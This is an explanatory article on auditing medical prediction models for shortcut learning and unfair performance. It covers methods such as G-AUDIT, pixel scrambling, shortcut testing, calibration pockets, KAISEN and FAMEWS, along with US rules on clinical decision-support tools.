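The researchers also trained a neural network to predict death and tested how well they could recover each attribute from its internal features. The resulting ranking of attributes agreed well with G-AUDIT's detectability scores, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the type of helper model. A single decision tree did as well as any other helper, so an audit that takes little compute can give a good idea of which attributes a network will encode, but it can't show whether the network will use them in its predictions.

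Vasopressor and ventilator use were also highly detectable. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 invented patients receive vasopressors and 60 of them die, compared with 40 of the other 800. The utility of vasopressor use is then 0.064 bits, higher than the 0.054 for a missing temperature. If both are fully detectable, the audit will rank vasopressors as the greater risk. But needing these drugs is a bad sign in any hospital, so a developer would probably keep that input and worry more about the missing temperature, although hospitals also differ in when they start vasopressors.

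Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that someone with medical knowledge must decide which of the high-ranking attributes are legitimate. The audit provides hypotheses about shortcuts, but deciding to remove an input requires other evidence.

### Hidden attributes in skin photographs and notes

The method reveals more when the inputs do not include the attributes. Drenkow and colleagues also audited a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs used to train models to distinguish malignant from benign lesions.

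| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three highest-ranking attributes have nothing to do with the patient. The researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions before the audit, so the helper models must have detected other traces of the original size, probably from the camera or clinic. ICT Health describes a dataset from two clinics that used different cameras. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer. One of the clinics also regularly placed a ruler in the picture. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed these risks.

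The third dataset contained 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins, each centred on a word that can express a doctor's bias. For example, a model must distinguish "the patient claims", which may imply doubt, from a mention of insurance claims. The passages covered the patient's credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour.

Medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for compliance and appearance. A model is therefore more likely to learn the habits of different specialties than to use race or sex directly. It could still perform unequally across race and sex, because every obstetrics and gynaecology patient in these records was female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. It was unclear whether the text should count as a cause or an effect of the label, so the researchers calculated detectability under both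 assumptions and found fairly small differences.

### Risks that the two scores miss

G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes, and an attribute with low scores may still be harmful. For example, the oximeter was not equally accurate for Black and White patients, yet race would score low on both utility and detectability in those data, because the two groups died at almost the same rate and a single reading gave little indication of race.

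The audit could also miss MIMIC-III's change of record software. A helper could easily distinguish CareVue from MetaVision records, but if patients died at similar rates under both systems, the software would have almost no utility. The change still badly degraded models that used the raw item numbers. In both cases, the problem is how an input relates to the patient, while utility measures only how an attribute relates to the outcome.

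Other tools, including AEquity, a dataset audit described in Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data to Improve Health*, look for bias in similar ways. False alarms can be a serious problem. When the data contained no shortcut, several of the detectors that *SHORTKIT-ML* applies to the features of medical images still reported one every time.

### Scrambling the inputs

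Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a test that needs no list of attributes. They assume that reliable signs of disease depend on structure, such as the outline of the heart in an X-ray, while traces of equipment also show up in the overall mix of dark and light pixels. They randomly rearrange the pixels within each X-ray, which destroys the anatomy but preserves that mix, and train a new model on the scrambled images. They treat any performance above chance as a measure of shortcuts. Compton and colleagues similarly identified the hospital from patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which also contained little anatomy.

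The researchers then estimate how well the ordinary model would perform at another hospital:

estimated external AUROC = home AUROC − scrambled AUROC + 0.5

For MIMIC-CXR, this is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5, or about 0.72. The study reports 0.73; the difference is presumably due to rounding. The table compares the estimates with actual external results. The X-ray models diagnosed five conditions, and the model trained on discharge summaries predicted readmission within 30 days.

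| Training data | Home | Scrambled | Estimate | Actual external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (CheXpert), 0.76 (NIH) |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.76 (NIH) |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 (NIH) |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 (CheXpert) |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 (Toronto) |
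| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 (Russia) |

Across all the datasets, which also included CT scans and lung sounds, home scores were too high by an average of 0.20 and the estimates were too low by an average of 0.04. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the second average, but the typical error is still only about 0.05 when direction is ignored. The worst estimate, for electrocardiograms, was 0.18 too low. For the CheXpert model, the home score was closer to both external results than the estimate was.

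Training on films from two hospitals did not remove the problem. Adding the NIH films to MIMIC-CXR raised the scrambled score from 0.63 to 0.68, which is consistent with Compton and colleagues' results for pooled films.

### How much of the drop is due to shortcuts

The model's score fell from 0.85 in Boston to 0.73 on CheXpert, which Ong Ly and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned several shortcuts. Shortcuts probably explain some of the fall, but even a model trained on CheXpert scored only 0.79 on CheXpert's films. About half of the 0.12 fall may therefore reflect films that are harder to read or labels that are less accurate. The other half could come from shortcuts or from any other difference between the hospitals. The CheXpert-trained model's 0.79 may also include some help from shortcuts in CheXpert.

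The same comparison makes the CheXpert model look less robust. Its score fell by only 0.02 when it was tested on MIMIC-CXR, but it scored 0.08 lower there than the model trained on MIMIC-CXR.

The scrambled score is also indirect evidence about the ordinary model, because it comes from a different model. It shows that the brightness of the films contains information about the diagnosis, but the ordinary model may rely mainly on anatomy. Subtracting one AUROC from the other assumes that brightness contributes separately, although the information in brightness and anatomy could overlap.

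Brightness can also reflect disease. Fluid in or around the lungs looks white on an X-ray, which changes the mix of light and dark pixels. Ong Ly and colleagues give the example of obesity, which may be visible in that mix and is a real risk factor for an enlarged heart.

Testing the models on scrambled films from other hospitals shows whether such signals transfer. The model trained on scrambled MIMIC-CXR films scored 0.50 on CheXpert and 0.51 on NIH, no better than guessing. This is the best evidence for the method, because the brightness patterns learned from the Boston films did not help the model at other hospitals. Some of those patterns may still have come from disease, since differences in scanner settings between hospitals could hide a real whitening of the lungs.

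Scrambling misses shortcuts that depend on position. In the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, infected patients' shoulders sat higher in the frame, which might barely change the mix of pixels. A model with such a shortcut could do worse at a new hospital than the formula predicts, so developers should not treat the estimate as a lower limit.

The close match for the discharge summaries, 0.59 estimated and 0.58 observed, may be partly luck. The Toronto summaries date from January to August 2020, at least seven years after the MIMIC-III ones and mostly during the pandemic, so the patients and the reasons for readmission may have differed. The researchers scrambled the word order and the letters within each word, but this does not change a summary's length, and longer summaries may simply belong to patients with more complicated illnesses.

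### Planting shortcuts to test a remedy

A developer who cannot tell which inputs are shortcuts can try to suppress them during training. One common method is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the training error. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) tested this method by planting shortcuts in MIMIC-IV.

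Their task was to predict length of stay in intensive care from 19 real variables. They added ten artificial variables that closely tracked length of stay in the training data but were random in the test data. They then compared four penalties:

- L1 penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.
- L2 penalises the sum of their squares.
- EYE combines the two and favours inputs that experts already trust.
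- Causal effect regularisation imposes a larger penalty on inputs with a smaller estimated effect on the outcome.

The planted shortcuts were difficult to remove. Across the study's datasets, weak penalties left them in place, while very strong penalties removed them but also destroyed the models' ability to predict.

A penalty on coefficient size can favour a shortcut over the real inputs. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two real inputs, and a shortcut equals that sum in the training data. A model can fit the data perfectly by giving each real input a coefficient of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2, or by giving the shortcut a coefficient of 1 and the real inputs coefficients of 0, for an L1 penalty of 1. L1 therefore selects the shortcut. Among perfect fits, the L2 penalty is smallest when the shortcut has a coefficient of 2/3 and each real input has 1/3, so the model still relies heavily on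 the shortcut.

In simulated data, the penalties worked for linear models when the shortcut overlapped only with trusted inputs, which L1 and L2 left unpenalised. They did not work for a small neural network. Causal effect regularisation also worked in harder cases, but the researchers had given it an effect of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other input, and a developer who knew that much could delete the shortcut instead.

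The planted variables were derived from the outcome itself, so they were probably stronger than most natural shortcuts. The test also favored the penalties because the researchers knew which variables they had planted. They trusted the 12 real variables whose correlation with length of stay was above 0.1. Without that knowledge, as in an ordinary dataset, the same rule would have classed all ten shortcuts as trusted and exempted them from the L1 and L2 penalties.

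## Auditing a trained model

G-AUDIT searches a dataset for possible shortcuts. Once a model has been trained, researchers can also test whether it relies on a particular attribute and look for groups of patients whose risks it gets wrong.

### What a probe shows

A *probe* is a small layer that researchers train to predict an attribute such as race or sex from a frozen model's features. If the probe does better than chance, the model encodes the attribute. The study of X-ray models across six collections used this method.

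A model may not use a patient attribute even when a probe can recover it from the model's features. Suppose a model has one feature that tracks fluid around the lungs and another that tracks age, and its final layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0. A probe could recover age from the second feature, but changing that feature would have no effect on the diagnosis.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained three disease models on the NIH chest X-rays and probed them for information about age. The probes predicted patients' ages with an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The disease models therefore encoded some information about age, although nobody had trained them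 to. Their error rates also varied with age, but the probes could not show whether the encoding was the reason.

### Shortcut testing step by step

Brown and colleagues changed how strongly the models encoded age and checked whether fairness changed too, a method they call *shortcut testing*. The six-collection study had correlated encoding strength with fairness, but without deliberately varying the encoding.

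For a model that detects fluid around the lungs, the test works as follows:

1. Give the network a second output that predicts age from the same features as the diagnosis.
2. Train many versions. In some, the age task pushes the shared features to encode age more strongly. In others, the researchers reverse the sign of its updates, which removes information about age. They used 25 settings with five random starts each, for 125 models.
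3. Freeze each model and measure its encoding of age with a new probe.
4. Measure how much each model's error rates vary with age.
5. Set aside models with an AUROC below 0.8, and correlate encoding with unfairness across the rest.

For step 4, they fitted two logistic regressions of the model's yes/no answers on age, one among patients with the disease and one among those without it, and averaged the absolute values of the two age coefficients. A result of 0.02 means the odds of a "yes" change by about 22% per decade of age.

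On one definition, a shortcut is an effect of an attribute such as age that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition allows for legitimate uses of age.

The researchers also dropped selected patients from the training data to widen or remove the age difference between those with and without fluid. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding were less fair.

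| Task and training data | Attribute | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| The same, difference widened | Age | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| The same, ages balanced | Age | About 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, CheXpert | Race | – | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
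| Acne, dermatology model | Age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The test did not support the claim that models trained on the balanced data used a shortcut. Some of these models encoded age about as strongly as models trained on the widened data, with probes predicting age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years for both. But the odds of a "yes" changed by only 1.6% per decade of age for the balanced data, compared with 47% for the widened data. This is good evidence that a probe result alone reveals little about fairness.

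The result for the original data is weaker than one would infer from its p-value. Removing age information made those models slightly fairer but also less accurate, so the effect only partly fits the researchers' definition of a shortcut. Losing accuracy can make a model fairer simply because its errors become more random. The race result is more convincing because some versions were fairer than the original model and performed just as well.

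Acne is much more common in younger patients, and the dermatology model missed it more often in older ones. Brown and colleagues found no clear sign that a shortcut caused this. However, the correlation of 0.18 is barely lower than the 0.22 they count as a shortcut in the X-ray data, and the difference could easily be due to chance, so the test does not rule out a shortcut. Other possible causes include differences in how the disease looks across groups, less accurate labels, and poorer measurements, as in the oximeter comparison.

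### Shortcut testing on intensive-care records

Brown and colleagues tested the method only on image models. It should be technically simple to apply to a neural network that reads hourly intensive-care data, such as the LSTM in the Boston mortality benchmark. A developer could add a second output for race, insurance, hospital or record software and follow the same steps.

Logistic regression and decision trees have no shared internal features to change, so a developer could instead resample or reweight the training patients to strengthen or weaken the link between the attribute and death. Brown and colleagues mention this as an alternative. The developer would also need another way to measure how strongly the model encodes the attribute, perhaps by testing how well the predicted risks alone reveal it, though real differences in risk would affect that measure too.

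Shortcut testing depends on a reliable measure of fairness, which is hard to get when few patients die. Only about 33 Black patients died in the Stanford cohort used to test the benchmark. Training 125 models would not help much, because all of them would be tested on the same 33 deaths, and a correlation that is clear in those patients might be absent in another group of the same size.

### Searching for local calibration errors

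An audit can also start from the model's errors, without the auditor having to suspect a particular attribute. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for sets of similar patients, called *pockets*, whose average predicted risk is too high or too low.

To form the pockets, the researchers train a random forest to predict the outcome. They count two patients as similar if many of its trees sort them into the same final branch, and an algorithm then groups similar patients. A second, simpler grouping gives more weight to inputs with a strong linear relation to the outcome. The researchers learn the pockets from one set of hospitals and test them on another, so that chance patterns in the first set cannot produce findings in the second.

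This audit covers APACHE IVa, a severity score that intensive-care units use to compare their death rates with expected ones. The full dataset has 91,713 stays at 147 hospitals, but the results below come from the 20,923 stays with a valid score at the 40 hospitals reserved for it.

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Error in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% | +2.9 (0.9 to 4.8) |
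| Mostly ventilated | 21.2% | 16.9% | +4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |
| Low risk, mostly without a blood gas test | 5.4% | 2.4% | +3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |

The low-risk group holds half of the stays, and APACHE IVa predicted more than twice as many deaths there as occurred. Lowering every predicted risk by the same proportion would leave the risks in this group too high and make those in the moderate-risk group too low. A newer model that the researchers trained on other hospitals in the dataset had no detectable error in any of the three groups.

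The search for pockets of errors was exploratory, because the researchers added it after examining the audit data for another purpose. In simulations where patients within each hospital or similar unit were strongly correlated, the method raised a false alarm 9.1% of the time, against a target of 5%. At a stricter threshold, the finding for ventilated patients would disappear, but the findings overall and for low-risk patients would remain.

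The method can separate two reasons why a model may be less accurate for one group. The group may include more of the kinds of patients for whom the model is wrong regardless of group, or the model's errors may differ between groups for similar patients. Modenesi and colleagues found both in synthetic data based on a commercial score used to choose patients for extra care. As a prediction of chronic illness, the score had almost no average error, but it was too low for the sickest third of records, which included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Within that third, the score also underestimated illness more for Black patients than for White patients.

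This audit does not flag a real difference in risk if the model predicts it correctly. It also handles small samples better than most audits, because it reports a pocket as untested when the pocket has too few patients, expected deaths or hospitals. In the intensive-care data, only two pockets had enough data to compare Black and White patients. The audit found no gap in either, but for most Black patients it could rule out only gaps above 5 percentage points, which is large when 8% of patients die. It could not compare Hispanic with White patients, because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in about four hospitals.

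The audit does not identify the cause of an error. In two chest X-ray models, it found a group of films for which the predicted risk of fluid around the lungs was 5 to 8 percentage points too high. Of the films used to define that group, 95% had been taken from the front. This pattern could arise if the models treated bedside films as a sign of illness, or if the labels were inaccurate.

The method is also weak at finding errors tied to an input that does not predict the outcome, because it groups patients by inputs that do predict it. In two simulations of such errors, it did worse than a method that searched the model's errors directly. Like G-AUDIT, it might therefore miss a problem such as MIMIC-III's change of software.

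### Disagreement between models

Two models can have similar overall performance but rank the patients in a particular group very differently. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, looks for groups in which this matters most. The audit needs outcomes, group labels and predictions from at least two models. It scores each group as

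*V* = 0.25*D* + 0.25*M* + 0.5*DM*,

where *D* is the difference between the models' AUROCs in that group divided by 0.30, and *M* is 1 − e^(−3 × death rate). For a group with a 12% death rate and an AUROC difference of 0.09, *D* is 0.30, *M* is about 0.30 and *V* is about 0.20. If the models had equal AUROCs, *V* would still be 0.08, so a high score can partly reflect severe illness.

Adu Bonsu trained a random forest and a logistic regression on MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, then compared them in 158 groups of patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. The models were supposed to be about equally good, with AUROCs within 0.02 of the best candidate's. The random forest was the best, at 0.802, but the logistic regression scored only 0.753, so their disagreement may mean only that the logistic regression is worse. A boosted-tree model scored 0.791 and would have made a fairer comparison with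 the random forest.

The models' AUROCs clearly differed by more than 0.05 in nine groups, eight of which consisted of patients with a heart-related diagnosis. These eight groups overlap heavily, so they are nearly a single finding. Only the group of all 3,386 heart patients was large enough for a reliable result, with a *V* of 0.19. Heart patients aged 80 or over had a *V* of 0.31, above the threshold of 0.25, but there were too few of them for this to be reliable. No group met the full criteria for high priority.

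The ranking was also unstable. Groups' scores in the test data had almost no correlation (0.03) with the models' disagreement in separate validation data. In simulated groups of 25 patients where the models did not differ, the procedure still detected a difference 60.6% of the time. Adu Bonsu reports these weaknesses and recommends using the results to choose groups for further study.

This kind of audit cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real pattern that only one model has learned. It may also miss a shortcut that both models share, which is likely when they train on the same records. Lactate, a test that doctors order selectively, was important to both models, but the study did not establish whether it caused their disagreement.

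### KAISEN and audits that fail silently

An audit may find nothing because the model is fair, because the groups were too small, or because the audit checked the wrong inputs. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) studied the last two problems using synthetic patients, for whom the right answers were known. Its method divides patients into groups, compares error rates, looks for a cause, adjusts the predictions and monitors them over time. This requires predictions, outcomes and group labels. Looking for a cause also requires access to the model and a list of inputs that may stand in for group membership.

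Its main measure is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the share of true cases flagged and the other in the share of false alarms. Roy and colleagues estimate the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect as

2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of patients in the smallest group who had the outcome, and 0.3 is an assumed rate. With 30 such patients, the result is 0.33. In the synthetic data, the gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases, but the test could not reliably have detected a gap that small.

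For the roughly 33 deaths among Black patients at Stanford, the formula, which assumes an equally small comparison group, gives 32 percentage points. With a much larger comparison group, it would be about 22 points, still a very large difference in the share of deaths a model catches.

KAISEN looks for the cause of a disparity by replacing one group's values for the listed inputs with values typical of another group and measuring how much the predictions change. It separately checks whether the first group's outcomes fit the predictions unusually badly, which could mean the labels are inaccurate. With the correct inputs listed, it identified the cause in all 144 test cases. When the researchers listed unrelated inputs, it found none of 48 real problems in the model. It reported no disparity in 36 of those cases and attributed the problem to the labels in the other 12. It gave no warning that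 anything was wrong.

KAISEN can therefore provide evidence that a model uses certain inputs, but only if someone has already chosen the right ones. It also gives only one answer, so when a cohort had both a model problem and poor labels, it reported just one.

Setting a different alarm threshold for each group reduced the gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 0.51 to 0.22, but a hospital would need to know each patient's group when using the model. Recalibrating the model separately for each group usually improved calibration but reduced the gap in only 19 runs.

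None of these figures describes real patients, and testing KAISEN on MIMIC-IV is still future work. The warning about small groups and wrongly chosen inputs applies more widely.

### FAMEWS for early-warning models

Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2024) designed *FAMEWS* to audit models that update a patient's predicted risk throughout a stay. They built it around a model that predicts circulatory failure in the Bern intensive-care data, and also tried it on MIMIC-III. The basic version needs only the model's prediction and the correct label at each time step. Given the start and end times of events, it can also compare how early alarms come.

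If a patient's circulation fails three hours after admission, the model can give at most three hours' warning, so FAMEWS groups events by the warning time available before comparing patients. It also corrects some measures for how common the event is, so that a group does not appear badly served just because fewer of its members have the event. FAMEWS measures warning time up to the event itself, so an auditor would still need to score the model before clinical recognition to learn whether staff already suspected the problem.

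With access to the model and the underlying records, FAMEWS also compares three possible sources of bias across groups: the measurements that define the outcome, the inputs that most affect predictions, and how often staff measured each variable. These checks can reveal that staff test one group less often, or that the model depends on different inputs for different groups. They cannot show whether those inputs would remain reliable at another hospital.

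FAMEWS is least reliable with small samples. Hoche and colleagues draw 100 random resamples of the test patients, calculate each group's performance in each one, and test whether the two groups' results differ. The test treats overlapping resamples as independent evidence, as the regional eICU comparison did. By a rough calculation, if a model were equally good for women and men, the test would flag one of the two as worse off about three-quarters of the time. The default settings also include groups with as few as one patient who had the event. The size of a difference and the number of patients it is based on are better guides than the tool's significance markers.

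### What US federal rules require

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money, requires hospitals to look for discrimination in such tools. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits discrimination through their use on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Organisations must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and must address the risk of discrimination from each one.

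In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

The duty to identify tools covers those that use a listed characteristic as an input, such as the many mortality models that use age. Insurance status is not a listed characteristic. As worded, the duty does not appear to cover the Boston benchmark model, which performed worse for Black patients but has no listed characteristic among its 17 inputs. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model.

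Developers will soon have fewer duties. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, since January 2025, federally certified record software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including the data used to build it, its known risks, and how the developer validated it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

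The HTI-5 rule removes both requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised it in October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled back its original proposal considerably but kept the removal of the AI disclosures. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026), so the old requirements still formally apply in early December 2026.

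The FDA separately regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Under HTI-5, hospitals will still have to check for discrimination, but they may have to negotiate with vendors for information that certified software must currently provide. A hospital that has the model's predictions and its own patients' records and outcomes can run a local calibration audit without the vendor's help. Shortcut testing requires retraining the model, which usually only the vendor can do for a proprietary product.
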